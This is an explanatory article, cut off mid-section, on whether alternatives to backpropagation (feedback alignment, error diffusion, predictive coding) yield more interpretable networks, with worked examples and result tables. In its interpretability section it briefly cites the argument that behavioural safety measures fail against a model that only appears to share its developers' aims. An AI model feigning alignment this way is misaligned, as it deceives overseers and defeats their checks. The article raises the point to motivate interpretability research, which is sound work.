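# Alternatives to backpropagation and whether they make deep networks easier to interpret

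## Backpropagation, its alternatives and what counts as interpretable

Backpropagation is the standard method for training deep neural networks, the programs behind modern image recognition, machine translation and chatbots. A neural network consists of layers of simple units called neurons. Each neuron multiplies its inputs by adjustable numbers called weights, adds up the results, usually applies a simple nonlinear function to the sum, and sends its output to the next layer. Training adjusts the weights until the network's outputs are close to those its designers want. A loss function measures the remaining difference as a single number.

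Credit assignment is the problem of working out how much each weight contributed to a network's error or success, and so how to change it. It is hard because a weight near the input affects the output only through the later layers, so its contribution to an error depends on weights and activity elsewhere in the network. David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams published the best-known version of backpropagation in 1986, and it has dominated the training of deep networks since.

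Neuroscientists and hardware designers have looked for replacements for backpropagation for decades, for reasons other than interpretability. More recently, people have suggested that some of these replacements would also produce networks that are easier to understand. Whether that is right depends on what the alternative rules compute and on what "understand" means.

### Backpropagation in a network of two weights

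A network with two weights in a row is enough to show the problem. The input x = 1 is multiplied by the first weight, w1 = 0.5, to give the value of a hidden neuron (one between input and output), h = w1 × x = 0.5. Multiplying h by the second weight, w2 = 2, gives the output y = w2 × h = 1. Both neurons are linear, so they apply no further function to these values. The target is t = 2, so the loss, ½(y − t)², is 0.5.

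Backpropagation computes the gradient of the loss, which tells us for each weight how steeply the loss rises or falls as that weight increases. It applies the chain rule of calculus, working backwards from the output.

- At the output, the slope of the loss with respect to y is y − t = −1. A larger output would lower the loss.
- Since y = w2 × h, the slope for w2 is −1 × h = −0.5.
- The error reaches the hidden neuron through the same connection, so the slope with respect to h is −1 × w2 = −2.
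- Since h = w1 × x, the slope for w1 is −2 × x = −2.

We can check the last number directly by raising w1 from 0.5 to 0.51. The output rises to 1.02 and the loss falls from 0.5 to 0.4802, a drop of almost exactly 2 × 0.01, which confirms it. Training then moves every weight a small distance against its slope. With a step size of 0.1, w1 becomes 0.7 and w2 becomes 2.05, the output rises to 1.435, and the loss drops to about 0.16. Repeating this step many times brings the loss close to zero.

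The backward sweep works the same way in a large network, with matrices in place of single numbers. It is efficient because it computes the error at each layer once and reuses it for all the weights leading into that layer, instead of testing millions of weights one by one.

### Why researchers want to avoid it

The slope for w1 depended on the value of w2, so whatever carries the error backwards needs an exact copy of the forward weight. This requirement is called weight transport, a name that Lillicrap, Cownden and colleagues (2016) credit to Grossberg in *Random synaptic feedback weights support error backpropagation for deep learning*. In their matrix notation, the forward step multiplies the hidden activity by W and the backward step multiplies the error by the transpose of W. *Deep Learning without Weight Symmetry* explains that in a brain, every synapse from neuron a to neuron b would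 need a partner of equal strength from b to a. Real synapses transmit in one direction, and Lillicrap and colleagues note that chemical transport back along the nerve fibre is orders of magnitude slower than neural activity. Quanta Magazine's *Artificial Neural Nets Finally Yield Clues to How Brains Learn* recounts that in 1989 Francis Crick, the co-discoverer of the structure of DNA, thought it unlikely that brains use backpropagation.

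Timing is another difficulty. *Energy-Based Dynamical Models for Neurocomputation, Learning, and Optimization* (2026) contrasts backpropagation, which alternates between a forward pass that produces an answer and a backward pass that distributes the error, with biological circuits, which run continuously and have no clear boundary between use and learning. Ororbia (2023), in *Brain-Inspired Machine Intelligence*, a survey of credit assignment methods, adds that the alternation needs precise external clocking and makes layers wait for one another. In the chain, w1 cannot change until the signal has reached the output and the error has travelled back.

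The wait also takes memory. The slope for w2 was −1 × h, so the network has to store the value h = 0.5 until the error arrives. A deep network has to store the activity of all its layers in this way, and Ororbia doubts that neurons store forward signals in order to learn.

Engineers who build physical neural networks face similar obstacles. Momeni, Rahmani and colleagues (2024), in *Training of Physical Neural Networks*, review devices in which light, electric currents or mechanical vibrations carry out the network's arithmetic. Such devices could save the energy and time that conventional processors use to move data between separate memory and computing units. But many physical systems offer no simple way to obtain the gradient. Designers often run backpropagation on a simulation of the device, called a "digital twin", but the simulation misses noise, misalignment and manufacturing flaws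 in the real device. *Backpropagation-free Training of Deep Physical Neural Networks* (2023) attributes this difficulty to backpropagation's need for perfect knowledge of the forward computation. Guo, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Local learning for stable backpropagation-free neural network training towards physical learning*, propose a method that uses only forward evaluations and test it on a simulated optical network.

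Momeni and colleagues also wrote, in 2024, that no method for training physical networks had yet matched the scale and performance of backpropagation in ordinary deep learning. None of these motives is to make networks easier to interpret. A learning rule that suits the cortex or an optical chip might produce a more understandable network, but only as a by-product.

### Local rules, and two kinds of alternative

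Most of the proposed replacements are local learning rules, which change a weight using only signals available at that weight, its two neurons or its layer. For w1 in the chain, those signals are x, h and w1 itself. Calculating its slope of −2 also required the output error and w2, which are not available there. The final weight, w2, does not have this problem, because its slope combines h with an error that the output neuron can compute as soon as it receives the target.

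Researchers differ in how strictly they define "local". Ororbia's strict definition requires locality in both space and time, so even using a running average of a neuron's recent activity partly violates it. Perin, Anselmi and Deny (2026), in *A method to automatically discover symbolic local learning rules*, treat locality as a matter of degree. At degree 1, a layer has access to its own inputs, weights and outputs. At degree 2, it also has access to those of the next layer. In a three-layer network, degree 3 covers everything downstream, so the rule is global. They note that local rules have practical benefits, mainly less communication between layers and the ability to update layers in parallel.

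Ororbia sorts the alternatives into six families according to where the learning signal comes from. For interpretability, it is more useful to sort them by what they optimise. A gradient-estimating rule approximates the gradient that backpropagation would compute, but by another method. The direct check on w1 above was a crude example, since it inferred the slope by changing the weight slightly and measuring the change in loss. A local-objective rule gives each layer or neuron its own objective in place of the global loss. For example, one could train the hidden neuron in the chain to copy its input. That objective drives w1 to 1 whatever the target is, leaving w2 to fit the target.

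Local learning rules can belong to different kinds. The cortical model in *‘Backpropagation and the brain’ realized in cortical error neuron microcircuits* changes each synapse using only the activity of the incoming neuron and an error present at the receiving neuron. Under idealised conditions, that error has exactly the structure of backpropagation's error signal, so the rule is both local and gradient-estimating. Hebbian rules, which strengthen a connection when the neurons at both ends are active together, often have no stated objective, but mathematicians can sometimes identify one afterwards. For example, a generalised Hebbian rule converges on the principal components of the data, the directions along which the data vary most. It makes sense to group such rules with the local-objective ones, regardless of what they fail to learn without targets.

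Some cases are borderline. For example, Perin and colleagues give every layer its own loss, but they choose those losses by searching for ones that reduce a global loss.

The distinction matters for the finished network. In the earlier chain, the loss reaches zero whenever w1 × w2 = 2, so the pairs (1, 2), (0.5, 4) and (−1, −2) are all perfect solutions. Gradient descent with very small steps, starting from w1 = 0.5 and w2 = 2, ends near w1 = 0.93 and w2 = 2.15. Any other rule that recovers the gradient exactly, starts from the same weights and takes the same steps will also end there, whether it runs on a graphics processor or in a model of the cortex.

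A learning rule that only approximates the gradient may reach a different solution from backpropagation, but nothing in the approximation makes interpretable solutions more likely. An early result fits this expectation. Lillicrap and colleagues trained a small network to recognise handwritten digits using fixed random backward weights, a method they call feedback alignment. They report 2.1% error, against 2.4% for backpropagation, and similar feature detectors in both networks.

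The copying goal instead leads to w1 = 1 and w2 = 2. The outputs are the same as before, but the hidden neuron is now easy to describe because it holds the input. So a local objective can select among solutions with the same global loss. This inference has to be checked against the evidence. A rule that recovers backpropagation's gradient gives little reason to expect a different trained network, while a rule with its own objective might produce one. The difference may not be an improvement, because a badly chosen local goal could make the hidden layer harder to read, or useless to the layers after it.

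### Three senses of "interpretable"

People want to look inside trained networks because tests of behaviour cover only the situations that testers think of. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, write that "we specify how models learn, but not what they learn". They argue that behavioural safety measures, such as training on human feedback or having testers try to provoke bad outputs, are not robust against a model that only appears to share its developers' aims. They survey mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to explain a model's behaviour by its internal mechanisms, and leave open whether present methods are good enough for the failures that matter most.

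Researchers in this field use "interpretable" to describe at least three different achievements, and much of their disagreement over learning rules comes from switching between these meanings.

A network has an *interpretable objective* if an observer can say in words what each neuron or layer is trained to do. *A general framework for interpretable neural learning* (Makkeh, Graetz and colleagues, 2025) gives a clear example, in which each of ten neurons receives an image of a handwritten digit and one element of the image's label, and is trained to carry the information the two share. Under backpropagation, a hidden neuron's task can be described only as "whatever lowers the final loss".

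In an *interpretable representation*, an observer can say what a trained neuron, direction or layer stands for. Kowalska and Kwaśnicka (2025), in *Unboxing the Black Box*, give the example of a detector that responds to images containing a curve. They define such features as directions in activation space, so a feature may be a pattern of activity across many neurons.

For an *interpretable computation*, the observer must also be able to say how the parts of the trained network combine to produce its output. To work this out, researchers look for circuits, which Kowalska and Kwaśnicka define as minimal subgraphs of the network responsible for a given task. The chain's computation is trivial to explain (multiply by w1, then by w2). In a large network, one can know that a neuron detects curves without knowing what the later layers do with that information.

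A clear objective does not guarantee a clear representation either. Suppose each of a thousand neurons is trained to carry information about the image that none of the others carries. That objective is easy to state, but the information a particular neuron ends up carrying depends on the images and may have no name in any human language.

### Polysemantic neurons and superposition

The most familiar obstacle to interpreting representations is that many neurons respond to several unrelated concepts. Researchers call these neurons polysemantic, and call a neuron monosemantic if it responds to a single human-recognisable concept. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes a neuron that might fire for city names, date formats, programming-language tokens and proper names, depending on context.

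One explanation is superposition, which Elhage and collaborators developed in *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022). A network can represent more features than it has neurons if it gives the features overlapping directions. For example, two neurons can represent three features whose directions are 120 degrees apart: (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87). When one feature is active alone, the dot product of the neurons' activity with each direction is 1 for that feature and −0.5 for the other two. Setting negative numbers to zero then recovers the right answer. When two features are active together, each gives only 0.5, and when all three are active, they cancel completely. The arrangement works well as long as features are sparse, meaning that few are active at once. But it makes individual neurons harder to interpret, because the first neuron now changes with all three features and the second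 with two of them.

*Toy Models of Superposition* connects this picture to real networks, where some neurons are polysemantic and others are cleanly readable. In the image classifier InceptionV1, the share of polysemantic neurons grows with depth, while in transformer language models, neurons in the early layers are often extremely polysemantic. The paper makes only cautious claims about what else carries over from toy models, particularly the geometry. Polysemantic neurons alone also do not prove superposition. A network with at least as many neurons as features could still represent those features along directions that do not line up with individual neurons, and every neuron would then respond to a mixture of features.

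If superposition is the main cause, a new way of computing the gradient will probably not help, since the network would still have more useful features than neurons. *Enhancing AI Interpretability with Localised Architectures* (2026) calls superposition an expected consequence of training highly connected networks and concludes that the remedy has to be architectural. That may go too far, because a local objective could penalise overlap between features directly. However, *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) reports that many attempts to encourage interpretable activations during training have reduced performance, and that superposition still returned.

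### The hypothesis and the main reason to doubt it

Makkeh and colleagues make the most direct case for local training. They argue that each neuron's goal is hard to understand intuitively in conventional networks, because backpropagation automatically turns one global error into adjustments for every neuron. If designers write the local goals themselves, they have that understanding from the start. *What should a neuron aim for?* (2024) similarly claims that its local goal functions express learning "in human interpretable terms".

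These claims are persuasive as claims about objectives, and close to true by construction. The stronger hypothesis, that local training also yields networks whose representations and computations are easier to understand, needs separate evidence. Makkeh and colleagues state that they prioritize the learning process over the resulting representation, and that their networks, which are mostly small and single-layer, do not yet scale to many layers.

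Lillicrap and Kording (2019), in *What does it mean to understand a neural network?*, give the best argument for doubting that alternatives to backpropagation make networks easier to interpret, although they were writing about conventional networks and the brain. Fewer than a hundred lines of code can define a network that learns to recognise objects, and practitioners understand those lines. They can also inspect every weight of the trained network and run any experiment on it, yet Lillicrap and Kording judge that none of them could say how it tells a cat from a dog. Most of the information in a trained network comes from the world rather than the code, and the world contains many details that no short formula can capture. Their example is balloons, which are made of rubber or foil and are often held by children and clowns.

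They support this with a point about compression. Three rules are enough to play unbeatable tic-tac-toe, while nobody knows a compact way to evaluate a position in Go. Networks trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, did not readily shrink below about 100,000 free parameters, and even the shrunken versions were not readable. If the complexity comes from the data, a network trained with a different learning rule will have to store much the same information.

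The argument is strong as a limit on how short a full description of a network can be. It is weaker on how the information is arranged, because two networks holding equal amounts of information may differ a good deal in how well they divide into parts that a person can study separately. *Convolutional Neural Networks as a Model of the Visual System* (2020) reviews the view that architecture, objective and learning algorithm are the right level of description, but also finds signs that shorter descriptions of the trained network are possible. The pessimism of 2019 is also somewhat out of date. Barez and colleagues note that by mid-2024 sparse autoencoders, which split a network's activity into separate features, worked on models with billions of parameters. Those models were trained with ordinary backpropagation, however, so this progress does not show that the learning rule was at fault.

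The experiment by Perin and colleagues comes close to illustrating the doubt directly. Their method builds a loss for each layer from simple products of nearby quantities, then learns how much weight each product should have. The result is a set of equations that a person can read. They tested it on three-layer networks whose input was a single row of 28 pixels from an image of a digit. On classification, the discovered rule reached 67% accuracy, against 71% for backpropagation. When the task was to reconstruct the input, Perin and colleagues found the learned weights "structurally similar" to those from backpropagation. A readable rule with a separate loss for every layer therefore led to much the same network. However, the networks are tiny and the losses were chosen to serve a global goal, so other local objectives might still do better.

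The gap between 67% and 71% complicates any such comparison, because a network that looks simpler after local training may just have learned less. Lillicrap and Kording observe that in complex domains the more compressed approximations tend to perform poorly. The accuracy gap is the difference in test accuracy between a network trained by an alternative rule and a comparable one trained by backpropagation. It measures engineering success, but it is also part of the evidence about interpretability. The most informative experiments are matched comparisons, which change the learning rule and keep the architecture, data and evaluation the same.

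## Feedback alignment and other fixed error pathways

The most direct way to avoid weight transport is to keep backpropagation's backward pass but replace the weights it copies from the forward path. Lillicrap and colleagues did this with feedback alignment, which sends the error back through random weights that stay fixed during training. The early layers still learn because the forward weights gradually adapt to the random ones.

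### The update rules

Backpropagation gives each neuron an error signal, then changes each incoming weight in proportion to that signal times the activity arriving through the weight. Feedback alignment keeps this step, and it also trains the output layer exactly as backpropagation does. The difference lies in how a hidden layer l gets its error signal δ:

- Backpropagation: δ_l = (W_{l+1}ᵀ δ_{l+1}) ⊙ g′(a_l)
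- Feedback alignment: δ_l = (F_l δ_{l+1}) ⊙ g′(a_l)
- Direct feedback alignment: δ_l = (F_l e) ⊙ g′(a_l)

Here, W_{l+1}ᵀ is the transpose of the forward weights into the next layer, F_l is a fixed random matrix, and e is the error at the output. The factor g′(a_l) is the slope of each neuron's nonlinear function at its current input, and ⊙ denotes element-by-element multiplication.

Feedback alignment still passes the error from layer to layer. *Direct Feedback Alignment Provides Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Nøkland, 2016) introduced direct feedback alignment, which sends the output error straight to every hidden layer, so the layers can all update at the same time. In a network that sorts images into ten classes, each hidden neuron receives its own fixed random mixture of the ten output errors.

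Random feedback helps as long as its signal is, on average, within 90 degrees of the one backpropagation would send. Lillicrap and colleagues write this condition as eᵀWBe > 0, where e is the output error, W is the output weight matrix, and B is the feedback matrix. The condition need not hold at the start of training.

### The chain with a feedback weight of −1

The two-weight chain of the previous section shows how a network can come to satisfy the condition. It starts with w1 = 0.5, w2 = 2, an input of 1 and a target of 2. If the error travels back through a fixed weight of −1 instead of w2, the slope for w1 is −1 × −1 = 1, whereas backpropagation gives −2. With a step size of 0.1, w1 falls to 0.4 when it should have risen, and the loss goes up.

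| Step | w1 | w2 | Output | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 2.00 | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0.40 | 2.05 | 0.82 | 0.70 |
| 4 | −0.03 | 2.16 | −0.06 | 2.13 |
| 8 | −1.14 | 1.67 | −1.91 | 7.63 |
| 12 | −2.44 | −0.44 | 1.08 | 0.43 |
| 16 | −2.58 | −0.77 | 1.99 | 0.00 |

By the fourth step w1 has turned negative, making the hidden value h negative too. The output is still too low, and with h negative, lowering w2 raises it, so the updates to w2 reverse direction. At the twelfth step w2 crosses zero and now has the same sign as the feedback weight. From then on the updates to both weights reduce the loss, and the output soon settles at 2.

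With very small steps, the quantity w2 + ½w1² stays constant, so the two weights move along a parabola until their product reaches 2, at about w1 = −2.43 and w2 = −0.82. Backpropagation from the same start ended near w1 = 0.93 and w2 = 2.15.

In *Random feedback weights support learning in deep neural networks*, Lillicrap, Cownden and colleagues (2014) mapped these parabolic paths for a similar chain. Most starting points led to a solution in which the forward and feedback weights agree in sign, but those in a small region did not. Our chain also has such a region. For example, when training starts from w1 = 2 and w2 = 0.8, the feedback pushes w1 the wrong way, but w2 learns fast enough to compensate, and the loss reaches zero at about w1 = 1.86 and w2 = 1.08. Starting near zero avoids the problem.

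The random weights influence a larger network by the same route. Every update to the first layer contains B, so information about B accumulates there. The first layer affects the hidden activity, which affects the updates to the output weights. Lillicrap and colleagues showed this by training one layer at a time while freezing the other. After one round, the errors sent through B had become useful for training the first layer. In a linear test network, the angle between the feedback alignment signal and backpropagation's started at about 90 degrees and soon shrank, though it never reached zero.

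### Why the alignment does not ruin the network

*Align, then memorise* (Refinetti, d'Ascoli and colleagues, 2020) explains how output weights that have to align with random feedback weights can also fit the data. It studies a two-layer "student" network that learns to copy a "teacher" network with random weights. Early in training, the student's output weights grow in the direction of the feedback weights. At the peak of this alignment phase, the first layer receives exactly the update that backpropagation would give it, but the output weights have learned nothing specific to the task. In the memorisation phase that follows, the output weights move partly out of alignment to fit the data.

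Many different sets of weights fit the data equally well, and the student settles on the one that overlaps most with the feedback. Refinetti and colleagues call this degeneracy breaking. It is easy when neurons can change sign freely, as h did in the chain, but ReLU neurons cannot, because they output zero for any negative input. To copy a teacher with two positive output weights, a ReLU student needs at least two positive feedback weights. A student with two hidden neurons has a 25% chance of drawing them, and a student with eight has about a 96% chance. Random feedback is therefore much more likely to work in a large network, which has spare neurons.

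Refinetti and colleagues also looked for degeneracy breaking in deeper networks. They trained four-layer networks with 100 neurons per layer on MNIST (handwritten digits) and CIFAR-10 (small colour photographs in ten classes). They then compared the weights of networks that started from different random values, using cosine similarity (1 for the same direction, 0 for unrelated ones). Pairs trained with backpropagation reached at most 0.01, while pairs trained with direct feedback alignment and the same feedback matrices reached between 0.5 and 1.

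This is the clearest evidence that an approximate gradient can change which solution a network finds. It probably overstates the difference, because the comparison matches neurons by position, so two backpropagation networks with the same feature detectors in a different order could still score near zero. Fixed feedback keeps the order stable because each neuron has its own permanent row of random numbers. A neuron's label from one training run might therefore carry over to the next, although Refinetti and colleagues did not test this. Fixed feedback does not make the labels easier to find, because random numbers determine which solution it favours.

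The theory also explains a well-known failure in convolutional layers. These layers apply the same small filter at every position in an image, so their full weight matrices consist of repeated blocks and zeros and are too constrained to align with a general random matrix. Refinetti and colleagues conclude that this makes it nearly impossible for convolutional layers to learn. Nøkland had reported zero training error even in convolutional networks, but fitting training images is easier than classifying new ones, and Nøkland claimed near-parity with backpropagation on test images only for fully connected networks.

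Alignment may not fully explain why random feedback works. *How and When Random Feedback Works* (2021) describes a proof that very wide networks can reach zero training error without their forward and backward weights aligning. *Learning with augmented target information* (2023) suggests that the feedback mainly puts information about the correct answer into the hidden layer. In its experiments, performance still improved with noise in the feedback matrix, and even with the error removed from the feedback. On this view, random feedback acts more like a separate target for each layer than like a poor estimate of the gradient.

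### Accuracy in larger networks

*Direct Feedback Alignment Scales to Modern Deep Learning Tasks and Architectures* (2020), by Julien Launay and three colleagues, became the standard evidence that the method could work beyond small image classifiers. Refinetti and colleagues describe its results as comparable to fine-tuned backpropagation on tasks from language processing to neural view synthesis. The architectures included transformers, which today's language models use.

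Later results are less encouraging. Researchers usually support a feedback method by reporting the network's accuracy and the cosine similarity between its error signals and the true gradient. Hao, Wan and Zhai (2026), in *What Accuracy and Gradient Cosine Miss*, show that both measures can look acceptable when most of the network has learned nothing useful. They trained residual networks, in which each block adds a correction to a running signal, on CIFAR-10. Backpropagation reached 60.7% accuracy, feedback alignment 34.5% and direct feedback alignment 29.7%, and both feedback methods had positive cosines. When they froze every block at its random starting values and trained only the input layer, the normalisation and the final classifier, the network reached 34.9%, slightly above feedback alignment.

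Scale was part of the problem. The random error signal does not weaken as a block's output grows, so in a slightly deeper network under direct feedback alignment the running signal grew from about 10² to about 10⁸. Normalisation at the end of the network then shrank the true gradient so far that the cosine in the later layers compared the error signal with numerical noise. A penalty on the size of each block's output reduced this problem, but the cosine still ranked the methods in a different order from every test of whether the blocks were useful. These figures come from one family of networks and one training recipe, but Hao and colleagues report that accuracy and cosine also did not reveal the failure in the other architectures and methods they audited. This matters for interpretability research because anyone who examined those blocks and found them simple would be studying parts that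 do no useful work.

### Learning the feedback

Lin, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Nonlinear Direct Feedback Alignment for Scalable Backpropagation-Free Training*, attribute the accuracy gap to the fixed matrix. In backpropagation, the path from the output error to a hidden layer depends on everything between them and changes with each input, whereas a fixed matrix stays the same. They instead attach a small two-layer network to each hidden layer and train it to predict the correct label from that layer's activity. They then use the derivatives of this side network to carry the output error back to the layer.

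| Network and data | Backpropagation | Direct feedback alignment | Nonlinear version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small convolutional network, CIFAR-10 | 81.36% | 71.59% | 78.62% |
| AlexNet, CIFAR-10 | 90.95% | 80.68% | 87.38% |
| ResNet-32 in 16 modules, CIFAR-100 | 67.98% | 15.24% | 50.45% |
| ResNet-32 in 3 modules, ImageNet | 69.22% | 44.20% | 61.28% |
| ViT-Tiny in 3 modules, ImageNet | 73.58% | 0.72% | 66.27% |

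ViT-Tiny is a small image transformer, so the last row shows that the success of 2020 did not extend to every transformer. Lin and colleagues also tested their two changes separately. On the small convolutional network, learnable feedback alone raised accuracy from 71.59% to 73.17%, and nonlinear feedback alone raised it to 74.60%, so most of the improvement required both changes.

The ImageNet results depend partly on ordinary backpropagation, because Lin and colleagues divided each network into three modules and used backpropagation within each one. They used the new feedback only between the output and the modules. With the finer division into 16 modules, the method still trailed backpropagation by more than 17 points on CIFAR-100.

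Other researchers have tried to train the backward weights. *Spike-based causal inference for weight alignment* (Guerguiev, Kording and Richards, 2019) did this in networks of spiking neurons, which communicate by brief pulses as real neurons do, and improved on feedback alignment in several image tasks. The method needs separate phases of stimulation in which the network corrects its backward weights. *Spike-based alignment learning solves the weight transport problem* (Gierlich, Baumbach and colleagues, 2026) proposes a rule that can run while the network learns its task.

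Spike-based Alignment Learning relies on random variation in when neurons fire. Suppose neuron i has a strong connection to neuron j, and j has a weak one back to i. On average, j then fires sooner after i than i does after j. Each connection weakens when its sending neuron fires just before its receiving neuron and strengthens when the order is reversed, with closer pairs of spikes having a larger effect. The strong connection therefore shrinks and the weak one grows. If both can change, they converge to their average. If only the backward connection uses the rule, it comes to match the forward one, as backpropagation requires. Without the random variation, weak connections might have no detectable effect on spike timing, and strong ones would dominate it.

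In a model of cortical circuits, Gierlich and colleagues found that networks with this rule developed much more like backpropagation networks than feedback alignment networks did. They also applied the rule to a deep convolutional network for image classification. According to a University of Bern press release, *Novel learning mechanism for brain-inspired networks* (2026), image recognition was much better than in models that cannot correct asymmetric connections, but classical backpropagation remains the most accurate. The better the backward weights match the forward ones, the closer the rule comes to backpropagation's gradient, so even a perfect match would give little reason to expect a more interpretable network.

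### Diffusing Blame

A fixed pathway can also have a structure that its designers choose. Yamada, Grillotti and colleagues (2026), in *Diffusing Blame*, a paper from the company Sakana AI, revive a rule called error diffusion, which Kaneko proposed around 2000 for problems with two classes. The network has an excitatory stream p and an inhibitory stream n. Each layer computes

- p_new = φ(p W_pp − n W_np + b_p)
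- n_new = φ(n W_nn − p W_pn + b_n)

where φ is a sigmoid (a smooth function that rises from 0 to 1), the b terms are adjustable constants, and all four weight matrices contain only non-negative numbers. The minus signs are part of the design and never change. The inspiration is Dale's principle, that each biological neuron either excites or inhibits all its targets. The equations are somewhat looser than that, since a p unit excites its own stream and inhibits the other.

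To handle ten classes, Yamada and colleagues number the hidden units and send unit i the error of output i modulo 10, so units 3, 13 and 23 all learn from the error on class 3. Each weight's update is the product of the activity arriving through it, the slope of the receiving unit's sigmoid and that one error, with a sign that depends on the streams involved. This is in effect direct feedback alignment with a matrix of zeros and ones instead of a random one.

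Yamada and colleagues needed three further changes to make this work. First, they subtracted each class's average error over a batch of images, because every image has one right class and nine wrong ones, and the raw errors would push the outputs down far more than up. Second, they widened the sigmoids, whose slopes can shrink the error signal almost to zero. Third, they started the hidden layers with stronger excitatory than inhibitory weights.

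| Version | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| Full method | 96.7% | 61.7% |
| Without centred errors | 96.4% | 13.8% |
| Without wide sigmoids | 25.3% | 46.6% |
| Without unequal starting weights | 96.7% | 56.2% |
| Without all three | 50.4% | 11.6% |
| Direct feedback alignment | 97.6% | 69.1% |

The component that matters most on one dataset barely matters on the other, which is a good reason to distrust results from MNIST alone. The comparison with direct feedback alignment is not matched, because that network could use negative weights and had about 8 million parameters, against 32 million for the error diffusion network. Yamada and colleagues did not train a classifier with backpropagation, so the experiment does not measure the accuracy gap between backpropagation and error diffusion. They did include backpropagation in their tests of reinforcement learning, where a program learns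 from rewards. Error diffusion scored higher than backpropagation on HalfCheetah, a simulated running task (5,494 against 3,520), and lower on the exploration game Craftax (20.9 against 27.0).

### What fixed feedback makes interpretable

With modulo routing, we can say in words what each hidden unit is trained to do. Unit 13, for example, learns only from errors about class 3. In direct feedback alignment, the corresponding description would be a list of ten random numbers. Modulo routing is therefore progress towards an interpretable objective, but not yet towards an interpretable representation.

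We can guess from the update rule what a unit will learn if it receives the error for class 3 (cats). Early in training, that error is positive on images of cats and negative on the rest, so an excitatory unit should come to respond more to cats. Later, when the network classifies most images correctly, the remaining errors come from the difficult cases. The unit might then respond to whatever separates cats from dogs, or to a background that often appears behind cats. Even a unit that responded only to images of cats could be detecting several unrelated features of those images.

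The sign constraint fixes the direction of each unit's effect on the class scores. An excitatory unit raises activity in its own stream and lowers it in the inhibitory stream, which would otherwise suppress the excitatory one. Both routes push in the same direction at every later layer. Since the classifier takes its scores from the excitatory stream, a more active excitatory unit can only raise them and a more active inhibitory unit can only lower them. This makes the computation simpler than in an ordinary network, where a unit may raise a score through one path and lower it through another. However, an excitatory unit raises the scores of all ten classes at once, and which class wins depends on how much it raises each.

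Yamada and colleagues suggest using the two streams to trace mistakes, by checking whether the excitatory stream wrongly amplified a feature or the inhibitory stream failed to suppress one. They list this as future work and report no experiment on it. Naming the feature would also require knowing what the units represent. The learning rule only determines how errors are routed. The benefit comes from the architecture, because a network with the same two streams and non-negative weights would have it even if it were trained with backpropagation.

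No study appears to have measured whether fixed feedback makes units easier to interpret. Apart from the similar feature detectors that Lillicrap and colleagues saw on digits, the nearest evidence comes from Lin and colleagues, who trained simple classifiers on each layer of their networks and found that the classes became separable in much the same way as under backpropagation. This shows what information a layer holds but not how its neurons divide it up. A direct test on error diffusion would take little effort. One could record which class excites each hidden unit most, count how often it matches the class whose errors trained the unit, and repeat the count in the same two-stream network trained with backpropagation, where about one unit in ten should match by chance.

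## Predictive coding and equilibrium propagation

In predictive coding and equilibrium propagation, the network's own activity carries the error, whereas feedback alignment sends it back through a separate pathway. When training supplies the correct answer at the output, the hidden neurons shift their activity, and that shift determines how each weight changes. *Backpropagation and the brain* (2020), a review by Timothy Lillicrap and colleagues, discusses the general idea that a brain could express error signals as differences in neural activity and use them to adjust its synapses.

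Predictive coding began as a theory of vision. In Rajesh Rao and Dana Ballard's 1999 model, higher areas of the visual cortex predict the activity of lower areas, and the lower areas pass up only what the prediction missed. Whittington and Bogacz (2017), in *An Approximation of the Error Backpropagation Algorithm in a Predictive Coding Network*, adapted the model to supervised learning, where a network learns to match known answers. In their version, the predictions run from the input towards the output. Once trained, the network gives the same answers as an ordinary feedforward network with the same weights.

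### Activities change first, then weights

A predictive coding network has value neurons, which hold the activity of each layer, and error neurons, which hold the difference between that activity and the previous layer's prediction of it. For layer l, the error is ε_l = x_l − f(W_l x_{l−1}), where x is activity, W is a weight matrix and f is the neurons' nonlinear function. The network's energy is half the sum of all the squared errors. Learning from one example takes four steps:

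1. Run the input through the network as usual. Every activity equals its prediction, so all the errors are zero.
2. Replace the output with the correct answer, which creates an error at the last layer.
3. Hold the input and output fixed, and let the hidden activities change until the energy stops falling.
4. Change each weight in proportion to the error at its receiving neuron times the activity arriving through it.

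The two-weight chain from the first section has w1 = 0.5, w2 = 2, an input of 1 and a target of 2. With the output held at 2, the energy is ½(h − 0.5)² + ½(2 − 2h)², and only the hidden value h can change. The table shows how h changes with a step size of 0.1.

| Settling step | h | Hidden error | Output error | Energy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.500 |
| 1 | 0.70 | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.200 |
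| 2 | 0.80 | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.125 |
| 3 | 0.85 | 0.35 | 0.30 | 0.106 |
| Settled | 0.90 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.100 |

*Inferring neural activity before plasticity as a foundation for learning beyond backpropagation* (Song, Millidge and colleagues, 2024) compares this process to a machine made of springs, in which each error is a stretched spring. One spring pulls h towards 0.5, the value predicted from the input, and the other pulls it towards 1, the value that would make the output exactly 2. The second spring is four times as stiff, because it acts through a weight of 2 and the energy squares the error, so h comes to rest at 0.9.

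The weights now change in proportion to 0.4 × 1 = 0.4 for w1 and 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.18 for w2. Gradient descent would change them in proportion to 2 and 0.5. The ratio of the w1 change to the w2 change is about 2.2 to 1 here and 4 to 1 under gradient descent, so no learning rate could make the two updates equal.

Each weight change uses only the activity and error at the two ends of the connection, and all the layers can update at once after the network settles. But the settling depends on w2, because the output error passes through it to reach h. Whittington and Bogacz's equations use the same weights for the predictions and for the signals that return from the error neurons. This form of predictive coding therefore makes the weight updates local but still requires weight transport.

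### When predictive coding reproduces the gradient

Whittington and Bogacz showed that the weight changes converge to those of backpropagation for certain parameters. The relevant parameter is the precision of the output layer, which sets how heavily its error counts in the energy. Millidge, Song and colleagues (2022) explain in *A Theoretical Framework for Inference and Learning in Predictive Coding Networks* that a very low output precision keeps the settled activities close to their forward-pass values, so the errors follow the same recursion as in backpropagation. If the output error in the chain counts for only 0.01, the weight changes are 0.0192 and 0.0050, about a hundredth of backpropagation's 2 and 0.5.

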